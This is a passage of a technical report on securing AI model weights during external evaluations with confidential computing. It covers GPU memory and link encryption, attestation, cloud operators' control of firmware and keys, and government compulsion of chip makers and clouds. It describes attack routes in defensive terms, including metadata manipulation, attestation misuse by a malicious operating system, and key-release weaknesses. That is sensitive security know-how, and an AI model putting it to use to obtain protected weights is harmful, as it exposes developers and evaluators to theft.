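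It is less clear whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its graphics memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects graphics memory, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus. But a firewall can protect memory without encrypting it, and encrypting the connections between chips does not encrypt the memory inside a package. A developer should assume that the weights are unencrypted in Rubin's memory too unless NVIDIA says otherwise.

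Leaving the memory unencrypted makes little difference against an ordinary software attack, since the firewall is supposed to keep the host out either way. It matters if the firewall fails or someone gets inside the package, because there is no second barrier.

### The links between graphics processors

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It would need at least 13 H100s, or six B200s with 183 usable gigabytes each, before counting the memory for calculations. The graphics processors exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections and through the switches that join them.

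Each graphics processor normally keeps its own share of the weights, so the links mainly carry activations. The activations are still sensitive because they can reveal information about both the weights and the evaluator's prompts.

Hopper chips offer two protected modes. In the first, a confidential virtual machine gets only one graphics processor, so there is no traffic between graphics processors to protect. The second, called Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine eight graphics processors and four switches, but protects only the PCIe connection. NVIDIA says that this mode does not encrypt traffic between the graphics processors and switches, and Gu and colleagues report that the reason was speed. The virtual machine can check the switches' configuration through attestation, but this does not hide the traffic from someone who taps the links. A tap would need physical access and probably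 very fast equipment.

Blackwell chips have dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. But in August 2025 the software still allowed only one B200 per virtual machine. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s with link encryption on. NVIDIA now says the B200 and B300 both support link encryption for up to eight GPUs.

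The encryption slows a model only slightly. Asad and Grunseid compared a 229-billion-parameter model with and without the protections and found that it ran about 1.5 per cent slower with them on four B200s and about 3 per cent slower on eight. The slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent with poorly configured software, and 10 to 13 per cent in training. An evaluation mostly runs a finished model rather than training one, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave the links unprotected.

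Eight B200s have 1,464 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for the trillion-weight model, but a model twice that size has to run on several servers. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list direct transfers between graphics memory and network cards as incompatible with the protected mode. Data going to another server would therefore have to pass through the main processor's enclave, which would encrypt it for the network. Asad and Grunseid consider such transfers harder under confidential computing but did not measure them. The Vera Rubin NVL72 should reduce the problem, because it joins 72 graphics processors and 36 main processors in one protected system.

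| Hardware | Weights in graphics memory | Traffic between graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | In the clear | In the clear in the eight-processor mode; none in the single-processor mode |
| Blackwell B200 | Almost certainly in the clear | Encrypted, for up to eight |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted, because the memory is outside the package | None in the August 2025 software, which allowed one per virtual machine |
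| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Behind a protection that NVIDIA does not specify | Encrypted, for up to 72 |

### What IBM and Ohio State researchers found

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its main driver, but not that of the firmware inside the graphics processor or most of CUDA, the software that applications use to run calculations on the processor. Gu and colleagues therefore had to study the system largely from outside. They changed the open driver to record its exchanges with the chip, loaded modified libraries to see when the closed software called them, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had AMD processors running SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but they could connect only one H100 to a confidential virtual machine.

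They first tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host. The host normally manages a graphics processor through a 16-megabyte area of control registers, so they read all 4,194,304 four-byte positions in it. With protection off, 7.94 per cent of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error code. With protection on, only 1,042 positions did, or about 0.02 per cent, and nearly all the others returned zero. The firewall hides most of the registers, but NVIDIA does not document what the remaining 1,042 do, so the researchers could not say whether any are dangerous.

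They then followed six kinds of traffic between the enclave and the graphics processor.

| Traffic | What is protected | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the chip's main controller | The contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and memory addresses |
| Memory transfers through that controller | The data | Timing, which separates 4,096-byte transfers from small ones |
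| Reports of memory errors | The reports | A pointer that moves when a new error arrives |
| Management of memory shared by the two processors | Most commands and completion signals | The queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Erasing memory | The commands, against changes | The commands themselves, and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and their data, including weights | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

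The first row shows how a host could use this metadata. The driver keeps a table of memory addresses in unprotected memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find the table by checking each page for a number that matches its location, then follow it to the command queues. The commands are encrypted, but the attacker can see when the driver sends one and can sometimes guess its type from its length. By changing the queue positions, the attacker may also be able to make the chip skip commands, repeat them or run them in a different order. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity, but they did not use it to extract any weights.

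The erasure signals have a similar weakness. The controller that erases memory can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it sends its completion signal unencrypted. A host might forge that signal before the erasure is finished. The researchers did not show that this would expose anyone's data, and the reset between customers erases the memory again.

These leaks seem more useful against an evaluator than against a developer. The timing and number of commands could reveal when a question begins and roughly how long the answer is, but they reveal little about any particular weight's value.

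The biggest gap for a developer is the last row, because CUDA moves the weights. The researchers saw the closed software collect encryption keys and call encryption functions. They inferred that it encrypts the weights, which they label "reasoned speculation".

Asad and Grunseid provide some independent evidence that data is encrypted as it moves between the GPU and the enclave. While moving 8.25 GiB (binary gigabytes) from a B200 to the enclave, they recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. If a large part of the data had crossed unencrypted, the software would have had less to decrypt. This is good evidence but not proof, because the test used a newer chip than the H100 and moved data in the opposite direction from loading weights.

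Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They recommend encrypting the metadata, making the timing of transfers less revealing and explaining what the exposed registers do.

### NVIDIA's own warnings and attacks on graphics memory

NVIDIA also warns that in the eight-processor Hopper mode, the software cannot replace the encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access could collect a large amount of ciphertext made with the same keys and try to break it. The copy engines can also run out of counter values. Transfers then fail, which stops the work but is safer than reusing a value.

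In both cases, NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the virtual machine, which creates new keys. The B200 also lacked key replacement in August 2025. During an evaluation, each restart requires another attestation and another release of the weights' decryption key, so the developer should keep its key management system available throughout the test. Breaking the encryption this way would be far harder than exploiting a known flaw in the main processor's enclave.

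Researchers have also attacked the graphics memory itself. GPUHammer, which Yang and Jog discuss, uses the Rowhammer method on an NVIDIA graphics processor, reading certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. This could corrupt a model and spoil a test, although changing bits is different from reading them. GPUHammer worked on GDDR6, memory that sits outside the package. Yang and Jog knew of no public attack of this kind on the HBM in server chips.

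Other studies have found that graphics processors leak information through their caches and electromagnetic emissions. Gu and colleagues point out that attacks exploiting these leaks usually require the attacker to run code on the victim's graphics processor. In the protected mode, a single virtual machine has the whole chip, so an outsider would first have to break into that machine. An evaluator whose code already runs on the chip would not need to break in, which is another reason to keep that code away from the model.

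### Dependence on the main processor's enclave

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode requires a confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights before they reach the graphics processor, stores the keys for the PCIe connection and controls what the graphics processor does. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine can copy the weights as they pass through or make the graphics processor send them back. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the graphics processor's protection.

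The software attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX therefore also threaten models on NVIDIA's chips, as do stolen Intel attestation keys. After an attack such as StackWarp, a hostile host could use the NVIDIA driver as any legitimate program would.

A developer also cannot rely on NVIDIA's list of supported processors to choose a safe one. NVIDIA lists AMD's Milan chips as suitable for the H100, but Shen and Qin have since broken those chips' attestation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires AMD's basic memory encryption but only recommends SEV-SNP, which adds protection against tampering. For valuable weights, the developer should insist on SEV-SNP or TDX.

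NVIDIA says that Blackwell is the first graphics processor capable of TEE-I/O. This feature could let the graphics processor read the enclave's private memory directly, while the hardware would encrypt everything on the PCIe connection. The driver would no longer have to protect each kind of message separately, an approach that left some metadata exposed. But the main processor has to support TEE-I/O too, and the software was not ready in the first half of 2026. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell still used transfer buffers, as did the B200s in Asad and Grunseid's June tests.

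The direct connection would bring a new risk. At present, the graphics processor receives only what the driver sends it. If it could read the enclave's private memory, a flaw in its firmware might also expose the evaluator's questions or the key to the weights.

### NVIDIA's certificates and attestation service

Before trusting a graphics processor, the virtual machine has to make sure that it is genuine and correctly set up. NVIDIA puts a unique secret key into each H100 during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. The check then works as follows, according to Gu and colleagues:

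1. The virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that links the chip to NVIDIA. It replaces the last one with its own trusted copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a signed report with up to 64 measurements of the chip's firmware and settings.
4. It downloads the expected values from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report.
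5. If everything matches, the user can let the graphics processor start work.

NVIDIA also runs a Remote Attestation Service that checks the report for the customer. A compromised or dishonestly run service could approve a graphics processor that should have failed. The customer can avoid this by running NVIDIA's verification program inside the virtual machine, where the launch hash can cover it. The program still normally needs NVIDIA's revocation data and expected values. It can work offline with stored copies, but NVIDIA warns that these may be out of date, so the program might accept a chip that NVIDIA has since revoked.

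The developer therefore depends on NVIDIA at every step, because NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware and decides which measurements are correct. Local verification removes the risk of a false result from a verification service, but it does not provide an independent check of the hardware.

NVIDIA's way of creating attestation keys has an advantage over AMD's. According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, NVIDIA's key depends on measurements of the firmware, not just its version number, so a different program should produce a different key. NVIDIA could still sign a special build for one customer and add that build's measurements to the expected values. A developer can make this harder to hide by saving the expected values in advance and rejecting any that appear shortly before the test, but doing so could also block a genuine security update.

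Secure boot has a similar limit. It stops a hostile operator from installing firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, but Gu and colleagues note that signed firmware can still have flaws. Attestation can reveal an old version with a known flaw, but not a flaw that nobody has reported.

### Threats inside and outside the hardware's reach

NVIDIA's mode also does not protect against bugs in the program that runs the model, or against what an evaluator can learn by using the model. Asad and colleagues list both among the attacks their C8s design does not address. If an evaluator uses a malformed prompt to take control of the program, the hardware will still protect the hijacked program from the host. Even if the program has no bugs, an evaluator can train an imitation on the model's answers, a method called distillation.

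How much an evaluator can collect depends on the access the developer allows. If the evaluator asks 10,000 questions and each answer contains 1,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, the answers take up 40 megabytes at about four bytes a token. If the evaluator also gets a two-byte probability for each of 100,000 possible tokens at every step, the total is 2 terabytes, twice the size of the trillion-weight model. These data would make a much better training set than the text alone, though they are not a copy of the weights. The developer has to control this by limiting queries and outputs.

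The table covers threats to the weights only.

| Threat | Are the weights protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host software | Partly | The firewall and encryption keep the host out, but a flaw in the main processor's enclave can let it in |
| Another tenant | Protected, if the main processor keeps tenants apart | One virtual machine has the whole graphics processor, and a reset erases the memory before the next customer |
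| Tapping the server's main memory | Partly | The data is encrypted, but TEE.fail can recover keys from repeated ciphertext |
| Tapping the PCIe connection | Protected, unless the attacker gets the session keys | The encryption changes with every message |
| Tapping the links between graphics processors | Not on Hopper; protected on the B200 | Hopper sends activations in the clear, and these can reveal information about the weights |
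| Probing graphics memory inside the package | Not | The weights are in the clear on the H100 and almost certainly on the B200, with only the packaging in the way |
| Malicious firmware | Partly | Secure boot rejects unsigned firmware, but not a flaw or back door in firmware that NVIDIA has signed |
| Flawed enclave code | Not | An attacker who controls the program has the same access to the weights as the program |
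| The evaluator's own queries | Not | The hardware cannot tell a test from an attempt to copy the model |

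## The cloud operator's hold on start-up code, attestation and keys

Even if Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's chips worked perfectly, a developer could still lose its weights to the company that rents out the machine. That company usually supplies some of the code inside the enclave, and it often checks the attestation reports and keeps the decryption keys. This is a large part of why ANSSI endorsed confidential computing only with reservations in October 2025. It recommends enclaves as an added layer of defence but calls them "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks.

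ANSSI bases this verdict partly on ten years of successful attacks. It adds that none of these enclaves has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and that the scheme has no profile for them. Some of its other reasons would remain even if the chips had no flaws. For example, an ordinary operating system is designed to trust data from its disk and network card. In a confidential virtual machine, the host imitates those devices, so it can send malformed data to try to take control of the system. Customers have to harden their software against this, and few have the expertise.

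### Start-up code that customers cannot check

When a confidential virtual machine starts, its firmware loads the operating system kernel, the kernel opens the file system, and then the program that handles the weights begins. The launch hash normally covers only the firmware, which the cloud operator supplies. ANSSI says customers often cannot review this firmware or add their own certificate for checking the next stage.

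The operator may also control the record of the later stages of start-up. Clouds tend to keep this record in a virtual TPM, a software version of the trusted platform module. Customers cannot review this software either. Some operators run the virtual TPM beside the hypervisor, outside the enclave. ANSSI says customers could not trust it there even if they had the source code.

Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (2024), show that checking only the firmware can be as bad as checking nothing. Applied to model weights, their example works like this:

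1. The operator starts an enclave with the approved firmware but a malicious operating system.
2. The malicious system asks the chip for an attestation report and has it include the fingerprint of a public key that belongs to another computer.
3. The chip signs the report, which lists a genuine processor and the right firmware hash.
4. The developer accepts the report and encrypts the key to the weights with that public key.
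5. The other computer, which need not be an enclave at all, decrypts the key.

The cloud operator can mislead the developer without exploiting a flaw in the chip or stealing an attestation key. The attestation report is genuine, but the developer cannot learn anything from its firmware hash about the operating system that chose the public key.

Engineers can close this gap by making the launch hash depend on all the software that loads after the firmware. The firmware carries a list of hashes for the kernel, its initial files and its start-up settings, and stops the start-up if any of these doesn't match its hash. One of the settings contains a hash of the whole file system, including the application. Changing any file therefore changes the file system's hash, and with it the settings, the firmware's list and the launch hash. But the customer has to put that list into the firmware, and the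 big clouds don't let customers change the firmware.

The operator can still access a fully measured system through a management agent, a program that carries out instructions from outside. Cloud machines often run one, and Scopelliti and colleagues warn that such agents can install software and change who may log in. If the approved image includes the agent, the hash will still be correct when the operator uses the agent to copy the weights. A developer should remove the agent, although ANSSI notes that customers who do so may lose remote administration.

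### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers verify

Scopelliti and colleagues grade clouds from 0 to 4 by how much a customer can verify. At level 1, the customer can confirm that the machine has a genuine, up-to-date processor with its protections turned on. Level 2 adds the firmware, level 3 the kernel, and level 4 the file system and applications. They tested AMD SEV-SNP machines in March 2024 and gave each cloud one grade for customers who trust the operator and another for customers who don't.

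| Cloud | Grade with trust in the operator | Grade without it | What held it back in 2024 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 | 2 | Its virtual TPM runs outside the enclave | Attestation of whole machine images, through the same TPM |
| Google | 4 | 1 | Closed firmware | Published hashes for the firmware, which was still closed in early 2025 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 0 | Stored attestation reports and closed firmware | Open-source start-up layer on its Intel TDX machines |

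Microsoft got the lowest grade because its customers could not request a report directly from the chip. They received one that the machine had stored at start-up. That report could not include a fresh random number from the customer, so the customer could not tell it from a replayed old one. Microsoft's paravisor, which was closed source at the time, fetched the report. Oo's *OpenHCL* describes a paravisor as firmware that runs inside the virtual machine with more privilege than the operating system and provides services such as the virtual TPM.

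Microsoft has since written an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, and says its Intel TDX machines are its first confidential product to use it. This is an improvement because customers need the source code to rebuild the paravisor and compare its hash with the one in the attestation report, as Rezabek and colleagues point out. It may not help every AI developer, though, because Microsoft's announcement covers Intel machines, and the 2024 trial with Anthropic used an AMD machine on Azure.

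Google's machines did provide fresh reports, but nobody outside Google could inspect the firmware. A second comparison, *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026), found in early 2025 that customers could compare the firmware's hash with a value from Google. A match confirms that the machine runs Google's firmware, but not that the firmware is safe. Google's Intel machines can also record the kernel and applications in registers that the chip reports on. However, the closed firmware makes those records, so customers have to trust that it does so accurately.

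Amazon got the best grade because it publishes its firmware's source code, and Scopelliti and colleagues rebuilt it and got the expected hash. For later stages, customers had to rely on NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), then introduced attestation for whole machine images on 23 September 2025, including on machines with graphics processors. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the hash covers everything in the image, including the applications. This largely answers ANSSI's complaint, published eight days later, that measurement stops at the kernel. But the evidence still comes from NitroTPM, so by Scopelliti and colleagues' rules Amazon's grade without trust would probably still be 2.

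Sources disagree about whether Amazon's isolation technology, Nitro, counts as confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count it, noting that an outside firm, NCC Group, has reviewed Amazon's claim that its staff cannot access customers' machines. Eisoldt and colleagues exclude it because Amazon both makes and operates the hardware. They are right to exclude it for a developer who wants protection from Amazon. Amazon has since added a component with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines isolated from each other (AWS, 2026), but a customer still has only Amazon's word that the server runs the proven code.

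Amazon's AMD machines sign attestation reports with a key that AMD derives for the cloud provider, and the reports identify the provider instead of the individual chip. This should help a developer reject reports from a thief's own server. Accepting only certain processors is one of the better defences against a stolen attestation key, but the developer cannot use these reports to do that.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust the operator on all three clouds. They suggest this is partly because companies working on a joint project often worry more about each other than about the cloud, which they regard as neutral. A developer and an evaluator may well feel the same, but Google was not neutral in the Gemini pilot, because it owned the model and verified the machine.

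### How weights can leak while the hardware works

A key service run by the cloud operator is the most direct risk. AWS says its service compares the measurements in a request's attestation document with those in the customer's policy for that key, and allows the request only if they match. This check protects the key from other customers and many intruders, but not from the operator, which runs the service.

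Some clouds let customers supply their own key ("bring your own key"). ANSSI says this does not solve the problem, because the customer must still trust the cloud to use the key properly. A hardware security module, a device that stores keys and uses them internally, could in principle check attestation reports itself before releasing anything. ANSSI knew of no such product in October 2025. Microsoft has since published the firmware of its Azure Integrated HSM, along with independent validation documents. Outsiders can now examine how the module handles keys, although Microsoft still owns and operates it.

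The developer can also write a bad release policy. A rule may allow requests from outside the enclave, perhaps because an engineer needed access during testing. The policy may also accept enclaves in debug mode, which lets the operator inspect them as they run. A good policy is still unsafe if too many people can edit it, since any of them could add a rule that gives them access.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for very dangerous models, keeping the key service offline except when an enclave has to load the weights. They also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. These measures suit an evaluation well, because the enclave needs the key only a few times and any other request is suspicious.

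The enclave's image, the package of software that the host loads, can leak the weights even if the policy is correct. If the cloud operator builds the image, the developer has to worry that the operator may have added code to send the weights out. If the developer builds it, the evaluator has the same worry about its own questions.

Even an honest builder can produce an infected image, because an attacker may have broken into the build machine or tampered with its tools before the project began. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that the build tools for an SGX enclave came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough control of the network could have replaced them. The developer would then approve the hash of the infected image, and the hardware would protect the infected program.

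### Reproducible builds and their alternatives

A reproducible build lets each party repeat the build, compare hashes and spot any code that a builder or an intruder has added. But ordinary builds rarely match, because compilers and packaging tools often insert details such as the date or put files in a different order. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the build into compiling the program, putting it in a container with its supporting files, and packaging the result as an enclave image. Each step has to be reproducible. In the Gemini pilot, the operating system build was not reproducible because it needed Google's private signing keys each time.

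Amazon's cloud used to pose a similar obstacle. Eisoldt and colleagues found that a closed Amazon tool modified each customer's image before launch, and customers could not retrieve the modified version to check it. A tool described in the forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* now builds bit-for-bit identical images for Amazon's new attestation system, so a developer and an evaluator could each build one and compare them.

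Reproducible builds work best when the builders have little in common. Suppose two build machines each have an independent 1 per cent chance of infection. The chance that both are infected is 0.01 per cent, and the attacker would also have to make the same change on each. But if both builders use the same compiler, and it has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a back door, the total risk rises to about 0.51 per cent. Comparing hashes would not reveal the back door.

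If a build is not reproducible, specialists can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code. This takes far more skill than comparing two hashes, and they could miss a small, well-hidden change. The parties could also use a third party's image that others have already checked. That saves work, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that someone has to make sure the checks are real.

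None of these methods shows that the source code is safe. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes the same point about attestation and recommends more openness about the software, though it acknowledges that open-source programs have had serious flaws too. A small enclave program with few outside components is easier to review, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty container and adding only what the model needs.

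### Releasing one key under three arrangements

Suppose a developer wants an evaluator to test its model on another company's cloud. The encrypted weights are already in the cloud company's storage, and an enclave on an Intel processor requests the key to decrypt them. The developer can handle the request in three ways.

The cloud operator can handle both attestation and key release. Its attestation service checks the enclave's report, and its key service releases the key. Microsoft's attestation service runs in its own enclave, but its code is closed, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers could compare the code's hash only with a value from Microsoft.

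The developer can instead keep the key on its own server and pay an outside attestation service, such as Intel Trust Authority, to check the report. The service returns a signed verdict, and the server releases the key if the verdict is favourable. If the developer left the key in the cloud's key service, the outside check would add little protection, because the operator could still use the key without going through the check.

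The developer can also have its own server check the report's signature, random number, firmware versions and hashes, so no attestation service can approve a false report.

The table lists who could obtain the key without anyone else's help.

| Who | Cloud's own services | Outside attestation service, with the key on the developer's server | Developer checks the report and holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
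| Cloud operator, through its key or attestation service | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud operator, through start-up code in the enclave | Yes | Yes, unless the developer can rebuild and check that code | Yes, unless the developer can rebuild and check that code |
| Outside attestation service | Not involved | Yes, by approving a false report | Not involved |
| Intruder in the developer's cloud account | Yes, by editing the release policy | No | No |
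| Intruder on the developer's key server | Not involved | Yes | Yes |
| Intel, or a thief with an extracted Intel key | Yes, by forging a report | Yes, by forging a report | Yes, by forging a report |
| Builder of the enclave image | Yes, unless others can reproduce the build | Yes, unless others can reproduce the build | Yes, unless others can reproduce the build |

Moving the key to the developer's server helps far more than changing who checks the report. An outside attestation service adds another party that could approve an impostor. It also receives the same incomplete evidence as the developer would, so it cannot improve a cloud's grade, as Scopelliti and colleagues point out. Intel's own service is a partial exception on an Intel machine. Intel can already forge reports there, so its service adds no new company to trust, but it adds another system that someone could break into.

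A developer worried about intruders on its own server can split the key. It picks a random string *R* as long as the key *K*, gives *R* to the cloud's key service and keeps only *K* ⊕ *R* (the bitwise XOR of the two). Neither piece alone reveals anything about *K*, so the enclave needs both. But the start-up code inside the enclave could still read *K* once the enclave rebuilds it. If the developer checks attestation reports itself, that code is the main way the operator could still get the key, apart from a flaw in the chip or an attack on the hardware.

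The evaluator needs to do its own check of the machine before sending secret questions. If it relies on the developer's verdict, a dishonest developer could approve an unprotected machine and read the questions.

### The cost in availability and expertise

ANSSI warns that a key server outside the cloud makes the system less reliable, because a failure of the server, the cloud or the connection between them can stop it. If each of the three works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently, all three work at once 99.7 per cent of the time (0.999³). Over a two-week test, that is about an hour of outage, compared with 20 minutes for the cloud alone. This could disrupt a commercial service that starts new machines all day, but an evaluation needs the server only when it loads the weights, so most failures would go unnoticed.

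The larger burden is the expertise that attestation requires. AWS's own key service has built-in support for attestation, but customers who use an outside key service have to write their own software to receive, read and validate the attestation documents. ANSSI describes checking firmware versions and security options as tedious and error-prone. A mistake can be as harmful as a dishonest attestation service. For example, if the developer's software does not check the random number, it may accept an old report.

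Existing products can do some of this work. Red Hat's *Deploy sensitive workloads with OpenShift confidential containers* describes a customer running its own attestation server in a separate, trusted environment while its programs run on Azure. In the C8s design, by Asad and colleagues, a service that itself runs in an enclave releases the keys, and the cloud's management system plays no part in protecting them. The developer then has to trust the supplier's code or review it. Asad and colleagues say that C8s treats the cloud company as hostile when it runs the hypervisor but trusts it not to tamper with the hardware.

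ANSSI wants cloud operators to publish the source code of their firmware and virtual TPMs, measure everything up to the file system, and let customers modify these components or at least reproduce the builds. In June 2026, *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* still cited national agencies' calls for open firmware and standard attestation protocols as conditions for independent verification.

A developer can avoid waiting for the operators by renting a whole physical server. ANSSI says customers can already build a fully measured system on such a server because they can install their own firmware. Scopelliti and colleagues left these servers out of their comparison because they cost much more and typically require a monthly subscription, but a month's rent is a small price for protecting frontier weights during a two-week test. The developer would still need specialists to build the system, and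 ANSSI still recommends that it choose a provider it trusts or keep the server in a building it controls.

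## Government orders to chip makers and cloud operators

The case for enclaves depends on chip makers and cloud operators being separate companies with little reason to conspire, but a government might order both to help it. The chip makers Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, and so are the cloud operators Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This separation therefore gives a developer much less protection from the US government than from either the chip maker or the operator. ANSSI points out that the vendors do not claim to resist an attacker who can coerce suppliers.

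The law in most countries clearly lets a government demand data that a company can already read, but it is much less clear whether a government can make a company build or sign something new.

### What each company could do under orders

A government that wants the weights in an enclave at a commercial data centre could order the chip vendor to sign firmware that copies decrypted memory to a place the host can read, and order the operator to install it on that one server. Alternatively, it could order the vendor to certify an attestation key that the government had created. The government could then pose as the enclave to get the key that decrypts the weights, and obtain the encrypted file from the operator.

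Without the vendor's help, the operator could let officials attach a memory interposer, start the enclave from an image they choose, or decrypt the weights with its own key service. A government could also order either company to keep quiet, including about a flaw the vendor has found but not yet fixed.

| Order | Would an attestation report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Vendor signs altered firmware | Not on AMD if the version number stays the same; on NVIDIA, only if NVIDIA does not add the new measurements to its expected values |
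| Vendor certifies a government's attestation key | No, because the signature and certificate are both valid |
| Vendor keeps quiet about a flaw | No, because the machine still counts as up to date |
| Operator opens the server room | No |
| Operator runs a different image | Yes, if the launch hash covers all the software that loads |
| Operator decrypts the weights with its own key service | No, because this happens outside the enclave |

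A register of approved processors would make a false attestation key harder to use. If the register lists only processor identifiers, the vendor could still certify a second key under a listed identifier. Listing the public keys would catch this, but AMD's keys change with the firmware version, so someone would have to keep the list up to date.

### Data that a company can already read

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The Act (18 U.S.C. § 2713) requires companies that provide communication or remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Remote computing means storing or processing data for the public, which includes renting out servers. Investigators still need legal process, normally a search warrant for a customer's files, and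 a judge can forbid the company from telling the customer.

An operator that has an encrypted weights file but no key can disclose only the encrypted file. If it also runs the key service, prosecutors can argue that it controls the decrypted weights. The developer can avoid that argument by keeping the key on its own server. Section 2713 does not require anyone to sign firmware, and a chip maker that has only sold a processor does not hold the files on it.

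At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. According to the Senate's record, he replied that he could not, but that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contests unfounded requests and asks the government to approach the customer directly.

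His answer was about data Microsoft is able to disclose, so it is not evidence that Microsoft would help to break an enclave. But it does mean a European data centre is no defence on its own. Section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French certification scheme for secure clouds, is meant to protect customers from non-European law, partly by limiting foreign ownership of the cloud company. ANSSI says confidential computing alone does not meet that section's requirements.

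### Section 702 and foreign targets

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the program's procedures each year. The Act's definition of a person includes companies and other organisations, so agencies can target a foreign AI developer or a foreign state institute if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence, but they cannot target an American company.

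The government can direct a service provider to give it "all information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection, and to keep the collection secret. This plainly covers handing over a target's stored messages, but it is debatable whether "assistance" includes building a new tool or signing a false report. The provider can challenge a directive, but only in the surveillance court, which usually meets in secret.

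Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024 to include other service companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Cloud operators were already covered. A chip maker that sells its processors outright has a good argument that it is not a provider, but a weaker one if it also runs an online service connected to its customers' machines.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection under it has continued. In April, Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) raised doubts about whether companies would still have to supply data after a lapse. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explained that they would, because the law lets collection continue until the court's last approval expires. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives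 that date as 17 March 2027. It also reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply.

A developer planning an evaluation should not count on the law lapsing. Congress may renew it before March, and existing orders remain in force until then.

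### Could a court make a vendor sign?

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from a suspect's phone. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much work the order involved and whether the FBI needed the help.

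In the best-known attempt to extend this power, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it would run only software that Apple had signed. The order therefore called for a signed file that would turn off the erasure and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. It suggested tying the file to the phone's unique identifier so that it would work only on that phone.

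A government would need almost the same thing from a chip vendor. The vendor would sign special software for one machine, and every other customer would still receive the normal version.

Apple replied that Congress had never given courts such a power, that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. The Justice Department argued that Apple was closely connected to the search because Apple's signature requirement was blocking the search. The department also pointed out that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, which would save its engineers the work.

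No appeals court settled the question. The government withdrew the California case in March 2016 after an outside party found a way into the phone. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request about another iPhone in February, and the government dropped its appeal after someone supplied the passcode.

A chip vendor could argue that it is further from the case than Apple was, since it sold the processor to a cloud company and has no dealings with the developer. But Apple also argued that complying would take weeks of engineering, and that argument would not help Intel or AMD much, because certifying one attestation key takes a single signature. They could argue more convincingly that one false certificate would give every customer less reason to trust the others.

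The Justice Department's remark about Apple's signing key also makes it harder to distinguish an order to hand something over from an order to make something, because a signing key is data the company controls. In 2013 a court ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to give the FBI the private keys that protected its users' connections. Its owner eventually complied, then closed the service. In 2014 the appeals court upheld the penalties against him without deciding whether the demand for the keys was lawful, because he had not properly raised that argument in the lower court.

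Vendors can keep signing keys in hardware designed never to release them. This makes it harder to give a government a copy of the keys, but a vendor can still use the hardware to sign whatever a court orders.

### British and Chinese powers

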